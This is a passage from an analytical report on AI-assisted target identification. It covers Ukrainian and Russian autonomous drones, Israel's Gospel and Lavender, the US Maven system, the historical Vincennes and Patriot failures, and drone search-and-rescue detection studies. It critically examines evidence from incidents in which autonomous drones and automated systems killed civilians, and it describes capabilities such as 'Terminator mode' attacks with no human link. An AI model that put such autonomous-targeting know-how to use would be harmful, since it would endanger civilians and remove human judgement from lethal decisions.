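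The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the number at either date. Successful strikes can increase tenfold while the hit rate falls, if launches rise faster. The starting number may also have been low. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which its factories built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

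#### Locking on from further away

Developers have extended the distance at which the software can recognize a target from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions, according to CSIS. This helps against jamming because the pilot can hand control to the software before the link fails. But the pilot then has to choose the target from a less detailed image. A vehicle 40 pixels wide at 300 metres is 12 pixels wide at 1 km through the same lens, and 6 at 2 km. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone that locks on at 1 km takes 36 seconds to reach the target, and a pilot who has lost the link can't correct a mistake during that time.

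In the Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив»*, Мартищенко quotes praise for software that finds a target from a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it. Such an operator formally chooses the target but relies entirely on the model to identify it. Holbrook's participants were in a similar position, since they had to judge a picture that had vanished from the screen, and they usually deferred to the robot.

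CSIS also reports that the software copes with decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Some models may do so for some objects, but the camouflage tests described earlier give reason to doubt the broader claim.

#### Interceptor drones

Software does more of the work when the target is another drone. Chomsky's *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* describes a Ukrainian system for intercepting the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at cities. An operator tracks the incoming drones, selects one and orders the attack, and the software then guides the interceptor. The defence ministry says 95% of the process is automated, but that could mean 95% of the steps, the time or the distance flown.

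*Human vs. Machine* describes another interceptor, Octopus, whose designers dropped human approval for each attack. The article argues that waiting for approval during a mass raid could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The case for dropping approval is stronger for interceptors than for strikes on the ground, because hardly any civilian aircraft fly over Ukraine and a large drone heading for a city at night is probably hostile. But Ukraine also flies many drones of its own, which the software has to avoid shooting down.

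### Delta and Avengers

Delta is the shared digital map on which Ukrainian commanders follow the war. It takes in video from drones and fixed cameras, along with reports from many other sources. According to Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, Delta shows both sides' positions on a live map, lets units share intelligence, and helps them plan drone flights. Vezha, a part of Delta, streams the video, and a system called Avengers searches it for military equipment. The Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* explains that users pick feeds by unit, place or mission while Avengers checks the connected feeds in the background. Someone then has to confirm each target and decide whether it is worth a weapon; Avengers does not fire any itself.

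Ukraine's drones produce more video than any team of people could watch. In 2024, the Avengers detection system was finding 12,000 vehicles and other enemy targets a week, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. By August 2026, according to ministry figures reported by Janes, the system was processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detecting 70% of all targets in real time. The ministry says it takes about 2.2 seconds on average to detect a target.

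Sources describe the 70% figure differently. In *Borrow What Works*, it is the share of enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the processed video that the software detects, which would be recall. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* calls it 70% accuracy "for unique units", which may mean that each vehicle counts once however many frames it appears in. A tank that stays in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second gives the software 300 chances to detect it, so 70% by that count is much easier to reach than 70% of tanks in single frames. The figure can't literally be a share of "all targets", because nobody knows how many vehicles the cameras never filmed.

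None of these versions includes a false-alarm rate, so a commander can't use them to work out how likely an Avengers alert is to be right. The published figures also concern vehicles and equipment, so they are a poor guide to how well the software would detect people.

The Cipher Brief warns that tired analysts facing 12,000 detections a week may approve them without properly checking. That averages one every 50 seconds, far too many for one person, but only about 17 a day each for 100 analysts. Whether analysts have time to check depends on how many share the work and how unevenly the detections arrive, and the article gives neither figure. It sensibly suggests finding out by recording how often analysts overrule the software and treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning.

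Delta's users verified more than 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets in two months, or over 2,000 a day. This is evidence that the army uses Delta heavily, but it doesn't show how many of those targets Avengers found, or how many strikes hit nothing or the wrong thing. The largest claim about replacing staff in Ukraine concerns other AI software, which CSIS says replaces 99% of human labour in analysing sound and text for intelligence.

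Drone footage in Delta also becomes training data for new models. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the Avengers AI Labs platform holds more than five million labelled battlefield frames, drawn mainly from Delta. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release of the data. Companies can train models on the platform but can't download the images. Ukraine gave British companies access in September 2026. This partly addresses the shortage of realistic data that Vasankari described.

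Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* lists two uses for the resulting models on drones. Some provide terminal guidance, correcting the flight path after an operator has marked a target. Others let a drone find targets itself within a set area. If such a drone also attacks the targets it finds, frames first used to help commanders will have trained an autonomous targeting system.

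### Gospel and Lavender

Ukraine's published figures are mostly about finding military vehicles, which can often be identified from a good picture. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used software to suggest which buildings and people to attack. Identifying those targets often depends on facts that no camera records.

Gospel recommends buildings and other sites as targets, from rocket launchers to the family homes of suspected fighters. Outside analysts don't know exactly what data it uses, but think it combines large amounts of surveillance data from many sources. These may well include drone video, though the public descriptions don't confirm it. A human analyst receives each recommendation and decides whether to pass it on. According to a Bloomberg report from before the war, a separate program called Fire Factory then assigns approved targets to aircraft and drones and cuts the time needed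 to plan an attack from hours to minutes.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that its targeting directorate produced 100 targets a day during the 11-day war of May 2021, when it had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Israel attacked half of them, which would be about 550 over the 11 days, but the Gospel software reportedly produced only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war. Kochavi's figure probably covers the whole directorate, which employs hundreds of people, so the software would not account for all of the increase.

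A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington policy group, found that Gospel lacked data on what wasn't a target, because analysts had thrown away the intelligence on sites they had examined and rejected. Developers need those rejected cases to train a model to distinguish targets from other sites and to measure its false-alarm rate. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

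In 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Lavender software had played a central role in the war in Gaza. The outlets shared the testimony with The Guardian. At one point, Lavender listed 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that the military approved its wide use after checking a sample of the list and finding it 90% accurate. They don't explain in the published testimony how Lavender reaches its results, so there is no good evidence that it uses drone imagery.

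#### The dispute over approvals

One of the officers said they spent 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and added nothing but a "stamp of approval". At 20 seconds per target, a single officer could review all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military's rules require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 account by Dwoskin, consider the initial reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect", and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

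The remedy depends on which account is right. If officers approved names without checking them, against their orders, the military could give them more time or better training. If commanders had decided that a certain error rate was acceptable, officers who approved names quickly were carrying out the policy, and training them to be more sceptical would change little. But the two accounts are compatible. A commander who accepts the list's error rate has little reason to allow time for long reviews, and that decision may explain why analysts spent only 20 seconds on each name.

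The reply also does not address the errors. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong to either group. That figure is an average, and men near the bottom of such a list may be much less likely to be fighters than those near the top. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how many of these doubtful cases to include. The figure also does not cover other people in a targeted man's building. Two of the officers said that the military usually attacked low-ranking men with unguided bombs, which destroyed whole homes.

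Outsiders can't settle the dispute with the evidence published so far. The six officers had first-hand knowledge, but they are anonymous and too few to show how the whole military behaved. The military knows much more but has an obvious interest in the answer, and its written rules are weak evidence of what analysts did under pressure. Nadibaidze and colleagues treat reports of this kind as signs of a trend rather than a definitive description, which seems right for Lavender. Records of how long each approval took and how often analysts rejected a name would directly test the account of rapid approvals.

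A system called Server in the Sky is much more clearly linked to drones. According to internal military documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026, Israel installed it on its Hermes 450 and Hermes 900 drones. Onboard software analyses camera and sensor data, detects and classifies targets, and determines whether to send the information to commanders, aircrews or ground troops. If one drone loses sight of a target, the system can transfer tracking to another. Haaretz reported extensive use over Gaza, where the drones' flight hours rose fivefold, and later use over Iran. The documents are good evidence of what the system is meant to do, but not of how often it is right.

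### Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts with drone video. The current system combines computer vision with other data to help staff identify targets, and passes the results to commanders, who decide on strikes. Kahn and colleagues don't specify how much of the system's imagery comes from drones rather than satellites or other aircraft.

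The staffing comparison mentioned earlier is between 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and over 2,000 in the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues repeat it and also credit Maven with cutting the time for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Their source is a 2024 publication by Probasco, who also co-wrote *Beyond Targeting*, so the two accounts are not independent.

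A reduction from 2,000 people to 20 is impressive even if the figures are only roughly right. But some of the reduction must be due to improvements in computers, communications and weapons in the two decades after 2003. The comparison may also leave out people who work elsewhere, such as those who label images and maintain the software. "Comparable performance" could refer to the number of targets or to the share of them that were correct. A fairer test would give two present-day teams, one with Maven and one without, the same targets and the same amount of time, and count each team's mistakes.

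The war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026 was a much larger test. Kahn and colleagues, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, write that US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively, and that senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Admiral Cooper estimated that the military's AI tools took seconds. The two estimates may refer to different tasks, since software can rank a list in seconds but an officer needs minutes to read it.

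Kahn and colleagues call such software a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short time. It probably helped, but the number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets planners had listed before the war. Without knowing how many of the targets Maven proposed, it is impossible to say how much it helped.

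Both sides in the war used thousands of cheap, semi-autonomous attack drones, according to The Cipher Brief. "Semi-autonomous" could describe a drone that flies to fixed coordinates without assessing the scene, or one that recognizes a vehicle and steers into it. The difference matters if the vehicle has left and a family car is parked in its place, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would still strike there.

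Nearly all the public claims about Maven concern speed. A faster system can reduce harm if commanders use the time saved to check targets again, or to strike a launcher before it moves next to a block of flats. If they use it to approve more targets, each target gets no more attention than before. The US military could find out which happened in Iran by comparing how long officers spent on each proposed target, and how many they rejected, with the same figures from an earlier campaign.

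## Investigated incidents involving autonomous drones and automated identification

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian attack drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, and exploded. The blast killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone's onboard software had picked its final target. The New York Times reported their findings on 24 August. The other detailed accounts draw on that report, so they add little confirmation.

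### The evidence from Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing type. Russia apparently began AI-guided test flights with it in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya that had attacked a Ukrainian site and carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Two days later, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia was using an autonomous version in large numbers. The July reports predate the three deaths, so officials didn't invent the autonomous Molniya to explain them, but the reports can't show that the fatal drone was autonomous.

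Meduza's *NYT*, a summary of the newspaper's investigation, lists the findings behind the Ukrainian conclusion. Each of them fits at least one other explanation.

| Finding | What it argues against | What would still fit |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, though the drones carried cameras | A pilot steering by radio | A fixed route, or a pilot steering through a fibre-optic cable |
| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | A pilot steering by radio | The same two explanations |
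| A small onboard computer | A simple autopilot | A computer that only navigates |
| Stored images of the terrain | Navigation by satellite signals alone | Flight to a fixed point, using the ground as a map |
| Code showing the types of target the model had learned | A computer that only navigates | Code that this drone did not carry or did not use |

The strongest evidence that the drone selected its own target is its code, which Ukrainian officials said showed the kinds of object it had been trained to recognize and attack, reportedly including propane tanks. A drone that carries such code and has no link to a pilot most likely picks a target from its camera images. A pilot is unlikely to have controlled it through a cable, because investigators would presumably have found the spool.

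The computer alone is much weaker evidence, because identifying the hardware doesn't show what software was running on it. It was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and is popular with people who build robots. The Insider reports that Nvidia identified it from photographs, and that Ukrainian military intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile.

Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage from this attack and several others. They had the best access, but they belonged to one side in the war. Reporters saw two other wrecked Molniyas and photographed the Nvidia computer in each. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's report.

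The accounts also disagree about which drone held the computer that investigators read. Tom's Hardware and Meduza describe unencrypted data from a drone in the 6 July attack, whereas The Insider reports that the computers were in the wreckage of other drones. Since about six drones flew together, the data could have come from one that flew beside the fatal drone. In that case, the finding about the fatal drone would be inferred from its resemblance to the others, which is reasonable but weaker than direct evidence. Russia has not acknowledged the incident, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026).

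#### What people chose and what the model chose

Russian operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported attacks on petrol stations across the city that morning, so someone had probably decided to hit petrol stations in general. According to the Ukrainian account, as the drone approached, the model searched the camera image for a type of object it had been trained to recognise and selected a propane tank at the station.

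Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Whether the targeting was fully autonomous depends on what counts as the target. The software chose the tank, but if the target was the station, people chose it and the software only chose where to strike, which is close to terminal guidance. The tanks at one petrol station might also qualify as a "specific target group" under the US directive, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

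The label would have made little difference to anyone filling a car at the station. The operators had no link that let them see the station or call off the attack. A model trained to find propane tanks would not stop the drone if people were nearby unless its developers had added a check for that, and the published accounts don't mention one.

According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the tank, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate failure was therefore in flying, and the model may have recognized the tank correctly. On the day of the strike, however, the regional governor said that the drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station. Ukraine's emergency service counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. Both reported locations could be correct if the wall was beside the station, and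 a published map of the impact would settle the question.

It is also unclear why the drone hit the building. Overhead images show where a building stands but give only indirect clues to its height, so the drone may have been flying too low. A gust of wind or damage from Ukrainian fire could also explain the crash. A pilot with live video might have steered over the roof, although piloted drones hit walls too. Much of the danger came from the people who chose the target, because a drone that worked as intended would have blown up a propane tank at a petrol station in a city.

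### The ten-drone test

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, has described a test in which people made even fewer choices. He spoke to New Scientist at an event held by the Ukrainian embassy in London, and the magazine published his account on 10 June 2026 in Matthew Sparkes's article *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*.

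SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software looked for targets and attacked them. The drones had no radio link and sent back no video. Kokhanovskyy said it was a single test and that "we never implemented it" more widely.

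Crews then flew piloted drones over the area to see what had happened. Kokhanovskyy gave the losses as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No footage shows the autonomous drones hitting them, but investigators concluded that they had. Artillery or other drones could have caused the same damage in a heavily contested area. Pictures taken just before the launch would have helped to rule that out, but the account doesn't mention any. It also doesn't explain what happened to most of the ten drones, because three successful attacks, or one if the soldiers were in the truck, would account for all the reported losses.

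The date is uncertain too. SOFX places the test about two years before June 2026 and during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have been speaking loosely, but an exact date would let someone check the story against military records.

The government has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says it probably won't. Ukrainian rules require a person to verify a target before a strike, and Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that he "would love to operate without that restriction". A manufacturer has an interest in making its drones sound capable. But admitting to a test that current rules would forbid carries some risk, so he is less likely to have invented the whole story.

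The account, if true, shows less about machine identification than the headlines suggest. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said of the drone. People had decided in advance that anyone in the area could be attacked, so the software only had to find people and vehicles, not distinguish fighters from civilians. That assumption may have been sound on a stretch of front that civilians had left, but it gave no protection to a medic or to a soldier trying to surrender.

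### Trials in Crimea and Russia's V2U

Ukraine has since gone beyond a single test. Mykhailo Fedorov, by August 2026 a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza writes that no deaths from these attacks had been reported, while Yildirim writes only that there were no civilian casualties, which doesn't rule out military deaths. Neither account gives the number of flights, the types of target or the share of attacks that hit the right target, so the trials are not yet evidence that the systems are safe.

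Earlier and more serious allegations concern Russia's V2U drone. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, an entry in an online database of AI incidents, summarizes six Ukrainian press articles from September 2025. According to the entry, the V2U can search for and attack targets without a communication link, and has attacked groups of people, including at a market. If so, the Zaporizhzhia strike was not the first time a Russian drone of this kind harmed civilians.

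The evidence for the market attack is weak. Software wrote the summary, which gives no place, date or number of casualties. Several headlines name Beskrestnov as the source, so the six articles may all repeat one person's statement. A drone that explodes in a market could have selected the crowd or a nearby vehicle, or crashed on its way to something else. The report on the V2U's hardware is more convincing, because Beskrestnov found the same arrangement of camera and computer, with no antenna, in the Molniya about nine months later.

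### The 2024 US strike in Iraq

On 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Iraq's government said that the attacks had killed 16 people, including civilians. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer-vision software had helped to find targets for these strikes, and that people checked its output at each step. One of the strikes in Iraq is reputed to be the first acknowledged AI-assisted strike to kill a civilian, but Moore described the software's role in the strikes as a whole, not in that particular one.

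Moore was describing the strikes as a whole, so the software may have found the site where a particular civilian died, confirmed a site that analysts already knew about, or played no part in choosing it. A civilian's death also does not show that anyone misidentified the target, because a bomb that hits a real weapons store can kill someone in the next street. To establish what the model contributed, an investigator would need the image it processed, the label and score it produced, and a record of what analysts knew before seeing the label and score. The aircraft included crewed bombers, so this was software-assisted targeting rather than an autonomous drone operation.

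### Vincennes and Patriot

The US military investigated two older failures of automated identification far more thoroughly. Both involved air-defence systems that track aircraft by radar, help crews to identify them and can launch missiles. Their software used rules written by engineers rather than learned models, but the crews had the same problem as a drone operator with an alert on the screen.

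In July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. According to CSET, Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported it as military and descending, and the ship fired.

According to CSET, the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", which suggests that they misread or missed it. People often describe the incident as a crew overriding a correct machine, but to override a system, an operator has to know its answer and reject it. Training sailors to trust Aegis more would do little for someone who has misread its display. A clearer display might help, as might a second person who checks the altitude without hearing the first report.

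The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Navy practice relied heavily on people to identify aircraft, with several trained sailors working on each radar track. Having several people involved did not prevent the mistake, perhaps because they had all heard the same warnings and the same mistaken report.

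During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot system misclassified two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and shot them down, killing the three people on board. Patriot, like Aegis, could either fire by itself while a person supervised or propose a target and wait for someone to fire. Army guidance made the automatic mode the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide.

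In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. According to CSET, training had emphasized "rote drills" over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged crews to engage early and trust the system. CSET quotes a researcher who concluded that with poorly trained staff, a semi-automatic system is "de facto a fully automated system".

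CSET attributes the crews' behaviour to automation bias, which is plausible, but two bad decisions are too few to establish it. The case against the Army's procedures is stronger, because they were designed for heavy missile attacks and the crews were operating in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board found fault with the protocols, displays and software as well as the operators, and described a chain of failures in which any one safeguard might have prevented the shot.

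The Vincennes and Patriot cases show that trust in people and trust in machines can each fail, and roughly how. They can't show whether either is safer, since the crews faced different threats 15 years apart.

### From one failure to a failure rate

An investigator who has traced one failure can't tell how common it is without knowing the total number of missions, including those on which nothing went wrong.

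The Patriot case is unusual because some of those totals exist. Crews engaged the nine ballistic missiles mentioned earlier and shot down two friendly aircraft. If those were all the engagements, 2 of 11, or 18%, were mistakes, which is the figure a commander needs when deciding how far to trust a Patriot alert. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. A pilot judging whether it is safe to fly needs the rate per sortie instead, which was about one in 20,000 over the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew.

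Even the number of autonomous Molniya flights is unknown. An article in sUAS News (2026) about the first AI-equipped Molniyas that Ukraine shot down reports that Russian forces typically launch up to ten at various times of day. The article also promotes the interceptors that shot some of them down. One fatal crash would be a rate of 1% if 100 had flown by 6 July, or 0.1% if 1,000 had. Either rate would mean little without the rate for piloted Molniyas attacking the same city.

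The number of fatal failures is uncertain as well. On 9 July, a drone set fire to another petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three. UNN described it only as a Russian drone, so it could have been piloted or autonomous. Investigators usually have to determine this from the wreckage, and a drone that explodes as intended may leave very little. An autonomous drone that hit a propane tank and exploded could easily be mistaken for an ordinary strike. Some of the AI-equipped Molniyas failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, so the best-documented drones are ones that malfunctioned.

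Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous drones may leave no operator logs or video for checking whether an attack was lawful. In Zaporizhzhia, maps and code preserved on the unencrypted computers partly made up for this, but Russia could easily encrypt the computers in future drones. The armies that fly these drones hold the launch records that would show how often the drones fail.

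## Civilian drone missions: search and rescue, policing, delivery and inspection

Croatia's mountain rescuers do much of their searching by looking through drone photographs for a jacket or a limb. Their drones photograph the ground every four seconds, producing more than 2,000 pictures a day. Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020) report in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* that a person takes 5 to 45 seconds to check each picture, so one viewer would need between 3 and 25 hours to get through a day's pictures. A learned model can process each picture in under a second and draw boxes around anything that might be a person.

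Most of those boxes are wrong, but rescue teams can tolerate these errors because checking a box on a screen takes seconds. The earlier example of the missing hiker assumed that somebody walked up a gully for every alert. In practice, a viewer first enlarges the image in the box, and nobody sets out unless it still looks like a person. A miss can do more harm than that example allowed, because the team may rule out the area where the person is.

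### Searchers with and without the model

Gotovac and colleagues posed people as typical missing persons on rocky, bushy ground in Herzegovina and photographed them from about 50 metres up. Forty-eight searchers examined pictures from four sites, two with boxes that a model had drawn around possible people and two without. Of the 203 pictures, 180 contained nobody, and the other 23 contained 31 people in total.

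| | Recall | Precision | Average time per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 7% | Under a second per picture |
| Searchers with the model's boxes | 72% | 46% | 18.5 minutes |
| Searchers without boxes | 66% | 53% | 25 minutes |

The model drew 398 boxes to find 28 people, which is nearly two false boxes per picture. Searchers rejected most of the false boxes. But the model had boxed 90% of the people and searchers found only 72%, so they also rejected or overlooked roughly a fifth of the correct boxes. At these speeds, one person would need about 12 hours to search 2,000 pictures with the boxes, compared with 16 hours without them.

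The model's boxes helped searchers at some sites and hindered them at another. At Popovo polje, they raised recall from 54% to 72%. At Stolac, the most difficult ground, recall was 63% with boxes and 76% without. The model had missed two of the ten people there. Searchers with boxes found one of those two 19% of the time, compared with 44% for searchers without boxes. The same picture showed another person whom the model had boxed, and the researchers think viewers concentrated on the boxes and neglected the rest of the picture. This explanation is probably right, but the researchers chose the example because searchers with boxes did so badly on it, and each percentage comes from only about two dozen people.

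The searchers therefore trusted the boxes too little and were too ready to assume that the parts of the picture without boxes held nothing. Gotovac and colleagues conclude that the boxes improved both precision and recall, but their figures show precision falling. A team with enough volunteers could have each viewer search a picture unaided before the boxes appear, though this would lose most of the time the boxes save.

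### What an empty search proves

A search coordinator divides the map into zones and estimates how likely each is to contain the missing person. When a team searches a zone and finds nothing, the coordinator lowers that estimate and sends people elsewhere. If p is the probability before the search and r is the chance of finding a person who is there:

P(still there | nothing found) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

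Suppose there is a 40% probability that the missing person is in a zone. If the search would find 95% of people there, an empty result reduces the probability to 3%, and the coordinator can reasonably move on. If it would find only 37%, the probability is still 30%.

In *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, a Croatian team (Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on pictures from a July 2024 trial with 28 people on Učka mountain. Its recall on those pictures was 0.95 where each pixel covered 2.0 to 2.5 cm of ground. In October, drones searched the same mountain in cloud and fog for 78 volunteers, who were hunting for hidden markers. At the same resolution, recall was 0.68 in one search and 0.37 in another. The researchers note that the July pictures showed fewer people, mostly grouped on one path.

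The drones also used the July figures to plan their own routes. The software updated the probability that an undetected person remained at each point:

m = m₀ × e^(−c)

Here m₀ is the starting probability and c is the detection effort so far, which grows in proportion to the assumed recall. The drone flies towards the places where the most probability remains. When c reaches 3, its map shows 5% of the original probability remaining. If the true recall is 0.37 instead of 0.95, the real value of c is about 1.2 and 31% remains, so the drone leaves too early. The formula also treats each look as an independent chance of detection, although a person under a bush may be hidden on every pass.

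Dumenčić and colleagues are more optimistic. On the first flight, the number of people detected rose over time much as the software had predicted, which they regard as strong support for the method. They could not repeat the comparison on the other flights because they could not tell individuals apart in the pictures or the pictures showed too few people.

The missing person's clothing also affects how far an empty result should lower the estimate. In test flights by Venkat and Anjali, the best detection rate for a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes was 7.5%. At that rate, an empty result would reduce the 40% only to 38%, so the coordinator should treat the zone as unsearched. When the same person wore a bright vest, they were among the detector's top candidates in up to 100% of frames from 90 metres, but in no more than a third from 117 metres. The detector's settings also matter,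 since the one that did best with a walking person at 117 metres almost always failed at 9 metres.

A useful search map would therefore record whether a drone flew over each zone, along with the flight height, the light and the missing person's assumed clothing. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend that developers report a detector's performance separately for each condition. Coordinators would then have a recall figure for smoke or dusk.

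### Searches for real people

In July 2025, Italian rescuers were looking for Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old climber who had disappeared ten months earlier on Monviso, a mountain near the French border. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, drones took 2,600 pictures of the north face in five hours. Software checked them in an afternoon and flagged a cluster of red pixels, which turned out to be the helmet on Ivaldo's body.

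The software was only partly responsible for the find. Phone data had already narrowed the search to 183 hectares. At the speed of the unaided Croatian searchers, ten people could have viewed all 2,600 pictures in a little over two hours, so the software mainly saved labour. A red helmet is also much easier to spot than a still person in brown clothes. A simple colour filter might have found it, so the find is little evidence of how well the software recognizes people.

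A team may learn little from a failed search, as in the case of Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker who disappeared in Japan in April 2023. The authorities did not use drones at first because dense tree cover made success unlikely. Private teams later collected 98.9 GB of drone imagery. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) reports that three computer-vision methods picked out only four images with possible signs of a person. Wu-Murad was still missing when Manzini and Murphy (2023) published *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*. Until somebody finds her, nobody can tell whether the software missed her or the drones never photographed her.

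The same doubt applies to a much larger search in Russia. *Свыше 90 тысяч снимков с воздуха в поисках Усольцевых проанализировал ИИ* (Иванчин, 2026) reports that the volunteer group LizaAlert took more than 90,000 drone pictures while looking for a family missing near Krasnoyarsk. A neural network examined the pictures first, and then a team of people did. At the Croatian speed, one person would need over 700 hours to view them all unaided, so a search of this size needs some filter. LizaAlert said that the drones had performed very well, but in late October 2026 it was still looking for the family.

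Successful searches are more likely to make the news. *Drone finds 2 missing boys in Prescott Valley ravine and creek* (Wirtz, 2026) reports that in November 2026, police and fire officials in Prescott Valley, Arizona, credited a drone with finding two missing boys in less than 30 minutes. A pilot watching live video can make such a find without a learned model, so stories like this are better evidence for airborne cameras than for the software. A full record of ordinary searches would be more informative. *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026) reports that the Norwegian Red Cross joined nearly 1,500 searches with drones in 2025. If organizations of that size recorded what any software marked and where each person was found, they could measure recall in real searches.

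Some researchers want software to advise the operator on the whole mission. In *Runtime Advocates*, Hernandez and Cleland-Huang (2025) had a language model play safety, ethics and regulatory advisers to the operator of a group of rescue drones. When conditions change, such as when the wind rises, the relevant advisers comment and the software summarizes their advice. The evaluation used written scenarios, so it doesn't show whether operators make better decisions with the advice. In one scenario, a drone had five minutes of battery left, and the safety adviser recommended either speeding up the delivery or landing safely, but the operator needed help choosing between those two options.

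### Police drones and inspection

Police forces also search for missing people. Venkat and Anjali cite pictures taken from about 300 metres during a police search over forest, which Nathan and colleagues released in 2026. Programs that flag anything unusual in a picture had a precision below 3.5%, or more than 27 false marks for each correct one. A standard person detector failed on the same pictures. That many false marks may still be acceptable in a missing-person search if a viewer can dismiss each in a few seconds.

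Police work on suspects needs a much higher alert threshold, because a false alarm harms somebody. Some forces send a drone to an emergency call ahead of their officers. If software labelled a phone as a gun, the officers might arrive expecting to be shot at. They would usually discover the mistake, so a force could publish how many of its weapon alerts were false. Misses would be much harder to count, because officers have little reason to check people the software didn't flag. To estimate them, the force could have people label a random sample of footage without seeing the software's output.

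Inspectors can measure misses more easily because they can put known targets in place, such as the replica landmines described earlier. Detectors trained on the Italian site lost accuracy at the American one, so a clearance team could lay replicas on new ground, fly the drone over them and count how many the detector misses before relying on its map. A bridge inspector could similarly test a detector on cracks that engineers have already measured by hand.

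### Amazon's delivery crashes

Amazon's MK30 is a delivery drone with six propellers and a maximum weight of 37 kg. On 16 December 2024, two MK30s cut their own power in the air during test flights at Pendleton, Oregon. The first fell from 66 metres, and four minutes later the second fell from about 56 metres.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents in the United States, gave the probable cause as an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update (reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), citing NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg, reports that the update had made the drone's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, more likely to give faulty readings in rain. From these readings, the software wrongly registered a landing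 and shut down the propellers.

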